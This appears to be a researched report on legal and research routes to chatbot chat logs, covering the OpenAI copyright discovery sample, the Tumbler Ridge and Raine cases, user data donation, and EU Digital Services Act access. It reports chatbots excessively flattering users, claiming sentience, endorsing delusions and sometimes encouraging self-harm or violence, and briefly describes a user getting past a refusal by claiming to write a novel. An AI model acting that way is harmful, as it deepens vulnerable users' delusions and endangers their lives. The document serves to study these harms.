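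In *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), the earlier case closest to a harm claim, users of a weight-loss app sought the chat logs of about 2,500 people. The judge worried about exposing "highly personal, irrelevant information", including users' anxieties about food, and ordered the parties to narrow the logs with search terms first. Wang distinguished that case because she considered the whole ChatGPT sample relevant. A company facing a claim like the brother's would probably cite *Noom*, and the claimant would respond with Wang's ruling.

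### What the publishers received

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. According to the News Plaintiffs, Wang said at a hearing a month later that this came to over a thousand per chat, and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the period for collecting evidence (fact discovery) ended. The publishers say this version still hid some of their names and web domains, which they needed for their searches.

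Apart from the deleted chats, OpenAI replaced 731,402 others, or about 3.7 percent of the sample the publishers had selected, because of what it called a processing error. They argue that the replacements made the sample underrepresent chats in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages. MLex reports that OpenAI denies blocking discovery and says it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on the work.

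In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of chats, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. According to Bloomberg Law, the chats dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. The order, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), required the two sides to agree on how to de-identify the chats. According to the publishers, an OpenAI witness then testified that the company had already assembled and de-identified the larger set by June 2023. In May 2026, OpenAI said that this set had been available on the inspection computers since April 2025, a claim the publishers say "makes no sense". If the publishers' account is right, OpenAI overstated how hard it was to prepare chats for outsiders, though that would not affect its argument that the chats are private.

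The publishers' motion also quotes a letter in which OpenAI said it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. An outside investigator could therefore receive a complete log and still not understand some of it. In discovery, a party can address this by questioning the company's engineers under oath, which few other arrangements allow.

In November 2026, the two sides were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

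### Why the sample can't explain one person's injury

The sample almost certainly contains very little about any particular user. If OpenAI stores at least 20 billion chats, a sample of 20 million includes at most one in a thousand. If the brother's messages were spread over 50 chats, all from the right period, the chance that even one was in the sample would be under 5 percent. An investigator who found one would not have the chats before and after it, and de-identification would have removed the details that showed it was his.

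The sample ends in November 2024, so it can't include any messages from the last four months of Adam Raine's life. It also predates the changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT in 2025, including the October update for users in distress. The law firm Anderson Kill says the sample excludes temporary and deleted chats.

The sample would be much better for finding out how common a failure was. If one chat in 10,000 involved a user who believed that strangers were following them, the sample would hold about 2,000 examples. Researchers could estimate how often such chats occur to within about 4 percent, apart from any errors in identifying them, and could read how ChatGPT had answered. Nobody has permission to do this study, because the sample exists for a copyright case.

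A plaintiff in a harm case could ask for a new sample and cite Wang's reasoning. If OpenAI argued that ChatGPT normally answers people in distress safely, ordinary conversations with such people would be relevant to that defence. But other judges don't have to follow Wang, and a sample of chats about mental illness would raise stronger privacy objections than a random one.

### The Tumbler Ridge ruling

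The lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, concern the chats of one known person. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people, six of them children, at her home and at the secondary school, and then killed herself. Survivors, relatives of the victims and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she then opened another.

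On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the Northern District of California refused OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already reported many of the chats. The magazine Mother Jones had published two articles about them that autumn, at least one of which relied on unnamed sources.

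Corley allowed narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested. These include conversations with "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. The parties have 14 days to propose how to seal them. She would not redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health.

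The judge set the release for 8 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that the plaintiffs planned to file new complaints that day quoting the chats at length, while the parties were still discussing redactions to the complete logs. The public may therefore see the plaintiffs' selection before the complete logs.

One person's lightly redacted chats are far more useful for studying a single incident than 20 million anonymous ones. A researcher could read Van Rootselaar's requests in order and see whether ChatGPT's answers changed after she opened the new account. The researcher would still need OpenAI's internal records to learn what its safety systems had detected, and evidence from outside the chats to judge whether ChatGPT made the attack more likely.

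### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that restricts when companies that carry or store electronic messages may disclose their contents. Courts have generally held that an ordinary civil subpoena does not override the Act, so people in lawsuits usually have to get emails from the account holder rather than the email company.

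Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The finding leaves open whether the Act could ever cover chatbots, and other courts could disagree with it. The Act is hard to apply because a ChatGPT user writes to a system that OpenAI runs, whereas an email company carries messages between two people. If OpenAI counts as the recipient, the Act lets it consent to disclosure, just as someone who receives a letter may show it to others. If it counts as a company storing the user's messages, it may need the user's consent. OpenAI did not cite the Act in either of its briefs to Stein about the 20 million chats.

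If a higher court applied the Act to chatbots, it would make little difference to the brother, who could consent to the release of his own chats. The ruling would matter more when the user has died. In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the Act allowed Yahoo to release a dead man's emails if the administrators of his estate consented, so a family like the Raines might be able to consent too. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would be in a weaker position because they are suing over the chats of the person who attacked them, and whoever administers her estate might not want to help.

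### Secrecy, disclosure and people mentioned in the chats

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the user could no longer speak for herself. OpenAI raised privacy concerns on her behalf while defending itself against claims that her chats might support. It cited British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked her to seal anything, and that the province opposed sealing. Although the question had been before her for more than a month, no person or organisation in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest.

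That last point is weak evidence that nobody had an objection. A classmate or relative whom the shooter described in a chat could not object to its release without knowing that the chat existed. Like the neighbour in the invented case, whom the brother accused of spying, they may learn about the chat only when a reporter calls. Faisal reports that some identifying information in the Tumbler Ridge chats will stay sealed, which should protect people whose names appear. In a small town, though, readers may recognise someone from a description alone.

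There are other good reasons for secrecy. Instructions for making weapons are dangerous whoever reads them, and a detailed account of how someone planned a killing or a suicide may lead others to imitate it. Bereaved families may not want strangers to read a relative's last messages. If people expect their chats to end up in court files, some may stop asking a chatbot about subjects they can't discuss with anyone else.

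The case for disclosure is strongest when the company's own conduct is in dispute. OpenAI has the chats and decides what to say publicly about its safety measures, while outsiders must rely on leaks they can't verify. If the chats become public, an independent psychiatrist and an independent software engineer can read the same exchange and disagree about it openly. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also had a good claim to decide what would cause them further pain, and they asked for only limited redactions.

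Corley's approach of releasing the chats and redacting specific passages seems better than sealing everything, as long as someone looks for the people mentioned in them. Neither side has much reason to, so a judge could appoint a neutral third party to read the chats before their release, remove bystanders' details and notify anyone the text might seriously harm.

### What the Raine filings leave out

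The Raine case illustrates how much the public can learn while the transcripts themselves stay sealed. The family's complaint quotes exchanges, gives dates and reports how OpenAI's moderation tool scored Raine's messages. OpenAI's answer to the complaint shows which parts of the record it considers helpful. Both sides have the transcripts, so each has strong reason to point out any misquotation by the other. A quotation that goes unchallenged is therefore probably accurate.

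Accurate quotations can still mislead. The family counts ChatGPT's mentions of suicide and OpenAI counts the times ChatGPT referred Raine to help, but the two counts may overlap. If ChatGPT told Raine to call a suicide hotline, both counts could include that reply. Neither count shows how many mentions were warnings, how many discussed methods, or whether the referrals became rarer over the months.

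The order of messages is especially easy to hide. Suppose a chatbot refuses a question and gives the user a hotline number, the user says that he is writing a novel, and the chatbot then answers the question. A company could quote the hotline number, and a family could quote the answer. Both quotations would be genuine, but neither would show how the user got past the safeguard. To judge a quotation from a court filing, a researcher needs at least the messages just before and after it, with their times, and a note of any reply that the user rejected or regenerated.

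OpenAI claims that Raine was already at risk. Discovery can test that claim better than any release of transcripts could, because each side can also demand medical and school records and question witnesses. The family loses privacy in the process, since a company that denies causing a death will want to know everything else that was going wrong in the person's life.

### Delay, settlement and the cases that reach court

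The publishers first asked for ChatGPT logs in May 2024 and received a searchable version in January 2026, about 20 months later. By their count, the wider dispute over evidence took at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences. Few families could pay for that, although a request about one or two accounts should be much simpler. During a lawsuit, the company may also change or withdraw the model, so that researchers can no longer rerun the conversation on it.

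Many lawsuits end in a settlement before anyone outside the case has read the evidence. A family may reasonably accept one for the money and to avoid a trial, but settlements often require confidentiality. A company has the strongest motive to settle when its logs look worst, so the most damaging conversations may be the least likely to become public.

The cases that reach court also tend to involve severe injuries and clear evidence, because lawyers who work for a share of any award prefer them. These lawyers are more likely to take on a death with months of surviving transcripts than a breakdown from which the user recovered. Lawsuits are less likely when users deleted their chats or their families never found them. Court files can establish that a chatbot gave a particular answer to a particular person, but the number of lawsuits therefore does not indicate how many other people received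 similar answers.

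## Obtaining logs from users and bereaved families

Most people who believe a chatbot harmed them will never sue the company. They can still choose to give researchers a copy of their chat logs, a practice called data donation. This doesn't require a judge, and the company only has to provide a working export button. Donors can also supply facts the company may never have had, such as a diagnosis. But researchers receive only what donors still have and decide to share.

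### The right to a copy

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them, normally within a month. The United Kingdom has kept almost the same rule, and California gives its residents a similar right. Many other users depend on whatever export feature the company offers.

In practice, the export feature has mattered more than the GDPR right of access. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on the ChatGPT histories of 300 people and describes the participants as exercising their GDPR rights. About half of them lived in the United States, where the GDPR rarely applies, but they could still export their chats.

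A formal request can get a user more data than the export button does because it covers all their personal data. A user in Germany, for example, could ask OpenAI for the classifier scores and safety summaries linked to their account. OpenAI might refuse part of the request to protect trade secrets or other people. The request also wouldn't cover the hidden instructions OpenAI gives to every user's chatbot, because those aren't personal data.

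Exports also vary between companies. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gathered exports from users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It had to handle each company's format separately, and could recover details such as search results only where the company included them.

### How a donation works

Researchers who study everyday use can recruit on websites where people do small paid tasks. Karnam and colleagues used Prolific, accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and paid them $5 for their conversations. Recruiting this way is inefficient for finding people who came to harm. SPIRALS, a research project based at Stanford University, instead asks on its website for people who have had a harmful experience with a chatbot. They can describe the experience without uploading transcripts.

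The consent form should explain what the researchers will take, who will read it and what they may publish. The form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' ChatGPT histories, gave the main risk as a breach of confidentiality through the content of the conversations. The form should also name later uses of the logs. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers went back to 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories and asked for records of their paid online work. The new form said the team might connect donors' answers to "prior research records", but didn't specifically mention their ChatGPT histories. An ethics board approved the study, yet a donor could easily have agreed without realising what the researchers would link.

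Valid consent is harder to obtain when the harm affected the donor's judgement. In the invented case, the brother might refuse because he thinks the researchers are following him too, or agree because the chatbot has persuaded him that the world must know. It would be better for researchers to ask him after he recovers, and again before they publish anything. The chats should be exported sooner, since he could delete one at any time. He could download the file now and decide later whether to donate it.

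Ideally, a program on the donor's own computer removes identifying details before the upload. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) did this for *How People Use ChatGPT* with 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, so the names and email addresses the program found never reached their server. Karnam and colleagues left out the file containing each user's profile, but warn that the conversations may still reveal who a user is. They keep the data on secure servers, share it with nobody outside the team, and plan to delete it within three years of finishing the project.

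When the logs concern a single incident, the donor should keep the original file and compute its hash before the program changes it. Otherwise nobody can later check the edited copy against the file the company supplied.

Participants can withdraw their data only if researchers can find it. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* promised students that they could withdraw at any time, but reports that its anonymisation prevents anyone from linking conversations to individual students. Both can be true only if each student keeps a code number that matches their file. Even then, researchers can delete the file but can't take back results already published.

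### When the user has died

The GDPR and British data protection law protect only living people. EU member states can make their own rules for the dead, however. France and Italy, for example, let heirs or relatives ask for a dead person's data in some circumstances.

Most US states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, which governs what an executor can obtain. If the user left instructions through the company's own tool for managing access after death, those override the user's will, which overrides the company's terms of service. The Act generally requires the user's consent before a company releases the contents of electronic communications, but is less strict about other files. Its definition of those contents borrows from the Stored Communications Act. If that law doesn't cover chatbots, an executor may find it easier to obtain a dead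 person's ChatGPT history than their email. A company that is unsure whether the law applies may still insist on a court order.

Many families will start with an unlocked phone or laptop, as the Raines did. They should avoid typing anything into the chatbot, because a new message can change its memory. Logging in with a dead person's password may breach the company's terms, so they may want to ask a lawyer first. The family can export the chats soon after the death and decide later whether to share them with researchers.

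Deciding whether to share a dead user's chat logs is difficult because the user never made that choice. Relatives may disagree, and the chats may contain complaints about them. US federal rules on research with human subjects define a subject as a living person, so an ethics board may have no formal duty to protect the user. Researchers can still agree with the family to leave some passages unread or unpublished, as long as they record how much they left out.

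### Nineteen people who reported harm

Written accounts of harm are often vague about when the harm began. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) drew on 185 reports by users and others, of which 86 gave a month and year. A chat log can supply dates and the exact words exchanged.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that chatbot use had led to psychological harm. Some uploaded their logs through a survey that the researchers ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and advertised publicly, as well as on a private social media site and by word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a Canadian nonprofit for people who have suffered such harm, which removed identifying details before passing them on.

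Etienne Brisson founded the Human Line Project after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he first searched Reddit for similar stories and wrote to about 25 people. Around ten replied, and their stories included six deaths or hospitalisations. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the group had almost 450 stories from 31 countries by June 2026. Brisson says that only about 5 percent of the cases began with somebody seeking therapy, but he acknowledges that the people who contact him aren't representative.

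Moore and colleagues excluded eight logs in languages other than English, along with files that were hard for a computer to read and logs with no apparent evidence of delusions. They then developed 28 codes, which are labels with written definitions, such as "the chatbot claims to have feelings". Five team members drafted the codes by reading samples of the logs, with guidance from a psychiatrist, and the team cut down an initial list of 53 over several rounds.

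There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. They checked the scoring on 560 messages using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.566 between the model and the majority of human coders, compared with 0.613 among the human coders. These figures use different versions of kappa, so the comparison is only approximate.

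The main findings were:

- The chatbot flattered or excessively affirmed the user in more than 70 percent of its messages, and implied that it was sentient in 21.2 percent.
- Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of theirs.
- After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.
- Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9 percent.

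Some of these percentages are probably too high. Gemini had already flagged half of the 560 test messages, and the other 280 were random. Among the random ones, Gemini applied a code 49 times and the human majority 25 times, and they agreed on only 19. Gemini's precision (the share of its findings that were true) was therefore 39 percent. The sample is small and accuracy varied greatly between codes, but Gemini appears to have labelled messages about twice as often as people did. The suicide figures are more reliable because two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal.

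The two longest logs also contain 48 percent of all the messages, while the shortest has only 125 messages. A percentage calculated across all the messages can therefore mostly reflect how a chatbot treated two people.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 17 percent in the text and 33.3 percent in a chart. Moore and colleagues repeat the higher figure in their online summary. Outsiders can't read the conversations to check which is right, because the team is not releasing them in full. It has published its codes, its software, the labels that Gemini applied, and short summaries and quotations. According to the ethics statement, the team had approval from an ethics board, de-identified every log before analysis and used only researchers trained in human-subjects research.

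### A donor in present danger

Most donated messages are probably weeks or months old, but a donor could upload a conversation from the night before. A researcher who opened it a month later might find that the donor had been planning suicide. Moore and colleagues' ethics statement does not mention a plan for responding to such a discovery. The team received the Human Line Project's logs without identifying details, so it would have needed the nonprofit's help to reach those donors.

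Removing names before anyone reads a log protects the donor's privacy but makes it harder to help a donor who is in danger. A clinician outside the research team could keep the list that links code numbers to contact details. As soon as a file arrived, a program could search its most recent messages for signs of danger. The clinician could then read any flagged messages within a day and decide whether to call the donor.

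The clinician has to read the messages first because false alarms are common. Researchers who read the flagged messages confirmed 69 of the 81 that Gemini had marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 it had marked as violent. A mistaken police visit could seriously harm someone who already believes people are watching them. The program will also miss people who use euphemisms, so the upload page should ask donors directly whether they are safe.

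The plan also has to cover risks to other people, since one participant in the study came to believe that they had to kill OpenAI employees. The consent form should explain when the clinician would break confidentiality and whom they would contact. People are entitled to know this before they donate their logs, even though some will then decide not to.

### What journalists and interviews can confirm

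Moore and colleagues checked the stories behind the logs in two ways. Journalists referred some of the participants after investigating the events, and their reporting supported the participants' accounts. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) also interviewed many of the participants for a companion study, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*. Some of the nine people they interviewed described lost sleep, lost money and damaged relationships. Moore and colleagues say that the interviews matched the logs.

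A reporter who has spoken to a user's spouse and employer can provide good evidence that a breakdown happened, and roughly when. Interviews with the person who supplied the log add less, because the log and the story come from the same source. According to Michigan Public, members of the Human Line Project spent a lot of time studying transcripts together in its early days. Some may therefore remember the transcript better than the events.

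Neither check shows that a file matches the company's record. Eleven of the 19 participants supplied files in JSON or as web pages. The other eight sent PDFs or Word documents, which gave the team no message times or model versions. Inventing 20,000 consistent messages would take a great deal of work in any of these formats, but changing one reply or removing ten embarrassing questions takes a few minutes. The broad patterns in the logs are therefore more trustworthy than any single quotation.

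A researcher could do better by watching on a video call while the donor requests the export and downloads it from the company, then recording the file's hash immediately.

The export can also show a little of the system state. Moore and colleagues found that ChatGPT's files include some messages the user never sees, typically from the system or its tools, and that these can influence a reply. They removed these messages and followed only one branch of each conversation. That made counting simpler, but anyone investigating a single incident should keep every message and branch.

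### Turning transcripts into tests

Researchers can also use private logs to test newer chatbots. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) divided transcripts from 18 of the participants into overlapping excerpts of up to 20 messages. They looked for excerpts that clearly showed one of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, and that made sense without the rest of the conversation. This produced 677 test histories, 589 of them unique, because some were used to test several behaviours.

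In each test, a model receives the excerpt up to one of the user's messages and writes a reply, which another model scores. The test then discards that reply, restores the original chatbot's answer, and continues to the user's next message, so every model responds to the same conversation. The method can't show what would have happened if the user had received a more cautious reply.

All 16 models tested did better than the original chatbots on delusions, and most were newer than the ones the participants had mainly used. The original replies showed delusional behaviour in 86.2 percent of cases, compared with about 70 percent for Grok 4.20 and 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4. Part of the improvement comes from the test's design, because the team chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, showed delusional behaviour in only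 50.3 percent of cases when the team ran it again. The rerun lacked the original chatbot's memory and hidden instructions, which may explain some of that difference, but the team couldn't measure how much. The test is useful for comparing models, but it can't show why a chatbot gave a particular answer to a particular person.

To protect the participants, a program replaced identifying details in the excerpts, and eight researchers then read them and removed what it had missed. They could not do this reliably for longer excerpts, so they are keeping those private. But a test built only from excerpts short enough to share can make a model look safer than it is. When the team added 350 earlier messages, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent.

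The paper is inconsistent about what it releases. According to its list of limitations, the team is sharing the code but not the data, but according to its ethics statement, reviewed excerpts are available under a data use agreement. The excerpts are short, but one participant contributed 99 of them, which could amount to more than a thousand messages about one person's life.

### Who donates and who is missing

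Few people share their chats even when researchers ask. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and obtained chat histories from 237 (21 percent). People who report harm are an even more unusual group, because they have to recognise that something went wrong. Users who still believe a delusion see no harm to report, and those who are ashamed may have deleted their chats. Five of the 19 participants in Moore and colleagues' study supplied only one conversation.

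The study also lacked a comparison group, so its figures can't show whether chatbots flatter people who develop delusions more than everyone else. Karnam and colleagues found that ChatGPT presented itself as humanlike in 47.1 percent of its messages to ordinary users. Their definition is different from a claim to be sentient, so the two studies' rates aren't comparable, but the result is a reason for caution in treating such language as a sign of danger. Applying the 28 codes to ordinary users' donated histories would be a good next step.

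Even a comparison group might not establish cause. López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman who became convinced that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself behind. Her logs show that the chatbot encouraged the idea, but she had also gone days without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, compares the problem to a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania rather than its cause, and heavy chatbot use could also be a symptom. Sarma and colleagues planned a study with Stanford that would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could show whether symptoms began before the heavy use.

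Donating chats can also expose people the donor wrote about. *Beyond Red Teaming*, an early proposal for donating AI chats from the NYU Center for Social Media & Politics, argued that these chats avoid the privacy problem of social media feeds, which contain other people's posts. It also noted that OpenAI's terms gave users ownership of their conversations. But owning a conversation doesn't give the brother the right to consent for the neighbour he accused of spying. Asking the neighbour for permission would reveal the accusation, and perhaps the brother's illness. Researchers should at least remove such people from anything they publish, and agree not to investigate who they are.

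### Why WildChat is a poor substitute

Any researcher can download WildChat, a collection of more than 4.7 million conversations. Its creators offered free use of OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their chats. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes two pop-up notices, the second of which asked users to accept that their data "may be published or shared". Some users still typed in sensitive personal information.

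The collection's one advantage over donated exports is that users couldn't edit the conversations afterwards, because the researchers' own server recorded them. But the typical conversation was very short, as these averages show. They count each exchange in the first two collections as two messages.

| | WildChat | Karnam and colleagues | Moore and colleagues' 19 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 2.6 million | 300 | 19 |
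| Conversations per person | 1.8 | 461 | 251 |
| Messages per conversation | 3 | 12 | 82 |
| Messages per person | 6 | 5,500 | 20,600 |

The participants who reported harm had fewer but much longer conversations than Karnam and colleagues' donors. Nearly 95 percent of WildChat's users had only one conversation, and just 837 met the minimum Karnam and colleagues set for their donors.

Even those heavy users may each be more than one person. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, replaced each internet address with a code, which researchers can use to link conversations that may come from the same person, but people in an office or university can share one address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 addresses that looked shared, along with their 677,000 conversations.

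People may also have behaved differently on a free public service. *Trust No Bot* (2024) suggests that such a service could attract sensitive or forbidden requests, while Karnam and colleagues argue that people may change what they write when they know others will read it. WildChat is still useful for checking how often a tool like Moore and colleagues' raises false alarms on ordinary chats. It is much less likely to contain anything like the brother's 11 weeks of conversations, in which the chatbot could draw on what he had told it before.

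## Obtaining logs from companies by law or by agreement

Donated logs leave out deleted chats, the company's safety scores and the chats of anyone who did not volunteer. Outsiders can sometimes get these records without suing the company. A regulator may demand them, a law may entitle researchers to them, or the company may agree to share them. Researchers' main legal right to data comes from Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA).

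| | Regulator's demand | DSA Article 40 | Voluntary agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The regulator | Researchers at a research organisation | Researchers, or the company itself |
| Who decides | The regulator, subject to the courts | A national regulator | The company |
| What they can ask for | Whatever the regulator's powers cover | Data needed to study a "systemic risk" in the EU | Whatever the company will offer |
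| What happens after a refusal | The regulator can go to court or impose a fine | The regulator can enforce its request, but a rejected researcher has few options | Nothing |
| Who publishes | The regulator, without trade secrets | The researchers, free of charge | Whoever the contract allows |

### Demands from regulators

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to report on chatbots that act as companions. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies profit from engagement, test for harm before and after release, enforce age limits, and use personal information from conversations. It did not announce any demand for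 particular users' chats.

A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw such an order, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce it. Outside researchers have no part in this process. They can read any report the FTC publishes, but the law bars the FTC from revealing trade secrets, and a report can take years. An earlier 6(b) study of social media and video services began in December 2020 and produced its report in September 2024.

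State attorneys general can also demand records, and they sometimes quote those records in lawsuits. For example, Kentucky's figure for Character.AI's US accounts came from the company's records.

Regulators are better placed than researchers to look into one person's case. At the 2022 inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, the coroner heard that 2,100 of the 16,300 posts she had saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The hearing came almost five years after she died, partly because her family struggled to get data from the companies. Ofcom can now require a service to hand over information about a dead child's activity, and can then pass it to the coroner, although some chatbots may fall outside that power.

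In the EU, another part of Article 40 lets regulators demand data and an explanation of how a company's algorithms work. They may use what they receive only to check that the company obeys the DSA, according to the law's text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

### From application to access under Article 40

Researchers can request a company's internal data under Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act. The article covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure, and researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025.

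Applicants must belong to a research organisation. This can be a university or a civil society group that does scientific research for its public-interest mission, according to *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. A freelance journalist would not qualify. Applicants must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must explain why the project needs each kind of data they request.

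Researchers apply through an online portal, with a separate application for each company. Every EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers may apply to the coordinator in their own country, which gives a first opinion, but the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base always makes the decision. OpenAI's EU company is in Dublin, so Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, would decide a request for its data.

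The coordinator has 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to decide, and can extend that if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which describes the data and sets when access starts and ends and how the researchers will read the material. For sensitive data, it can require a data enclave, a controlled environment from which researchers cannot remove the records. It also publishes a summary of the request.

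The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. Commercial interests alone are not an automatic reason to refuse, though they may justify tighter security. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. It may struggle to reject a weak objection, because the company holds most of the evidence about what its systems can do.

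If the coordinator rules against a company, the company can ask for mediation within five working days. The coordinator may decline. If it accepts, it and the company have 20 working days from the mediation request to appoint a mediator and at most 40 more to reach a deal, at the company's expense. The coordinator does not have to change its ruling, and the company can go to court at any stage. Matheson, an Irish law firm, says a company that thinks the researcher is entitled to no data may need to appeal as soon as the data request arrives. A researcher whose application fails receives the coordinator's reasons, but the regulation provides no mediation for researchers.

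If everyone takes the full time allowed, a dispute ends about 33 weeks after the application, not counting extensions or lawsuits. The procedure doesn't require the company to stop its routine deletion in the meantime. If a user deleted a chat on the day the researchers applied, OpenAI would ordinarily have erased it more than six months before they could look for it.

Once access begins, the company must also explain the data, for example with codebooks and records of changes to its systems. OpenAI told the publishers in the copyright case that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its logs, so it might have to write some.

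The researchers may publish their findings but can't share the data, even with peer reviewers. They need a new application to reuse the data for another project. A second team could check the result only by applying for the same records, and the published summary would help it describe them in the application.

### Whether Article 40 covers private chats

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. As of early December 2026, researchers therefore can't yet use Article 40 to obtain data from OpenAI. ChatGPT appears to be the only stand-alone chatbot with this status. Claude, Character.AI and the Gemini app don't have it. A chatbot built into a designated service can still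 come under the rules indirectly, as Grok does on X.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission designated ChatGPT because of its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that many conversations involve no web search, and that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging. The legal scholar Daphne Keller notes in *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that Facebook's designation also excluded private messages. OpenAI could cite both examples to argue that the designation doesn't cover chats that involve no web search.

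Researchers would have good arguments too. Companies must assess risks from their service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a related system. Coimisiún na Meán says applicants can request any type of data that meets the legal conditions. The delegated regulation's examples include individual users' engagement histories, test results for new features, and content moderation records. They don't include private conversations, but the list isn't meant to be complete.

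A request for chats in which ChatGPT searched the web probably has the best chance of succeeding, since those chats clearly involve the designated service. It would miss much of what matters in cases of delusion, because someone can discuss a conspiracy with ChatGPT all night without triggering a web search. Researchers could also ask for classifier scores, test results and the dates of safety updates, which are less private than transcripts and would help establish the system state.

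The purpose of the research matters as much as the type of data. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), systemic risks include serious harm to people's mental well-being. A study of how ChatGPT answers EU users who describe being followed could qualify, but an application to find out what it told one particular man almost certainly would not. The sister in the invented case therefore couldn't use Article 40 to check her story, even if her brother lived in Germany. Article 40 is much better suited to showing how common a failure is.

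A separate rule, Article 40(12), gives a wider group of researchers access to data that anyone can see on a service. Nonprofit groups can use this rule without going through the vetting. For a chatbot, the data might include conversations that users have made public, but it does not include private ones.

Researchers have so far received nothing under Article 40(4). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarises a talk that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, gave that September. She reported that coordinators were questioning applicants over several rounds and had not approved any applications, and she described the data catalogues that companies must publish as superficial. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, filed one of the first requests, asking Google how often people still visit websites after reading its AI-written search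 summaries. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using its access, but Weller's account implies that it was still waiting for access.

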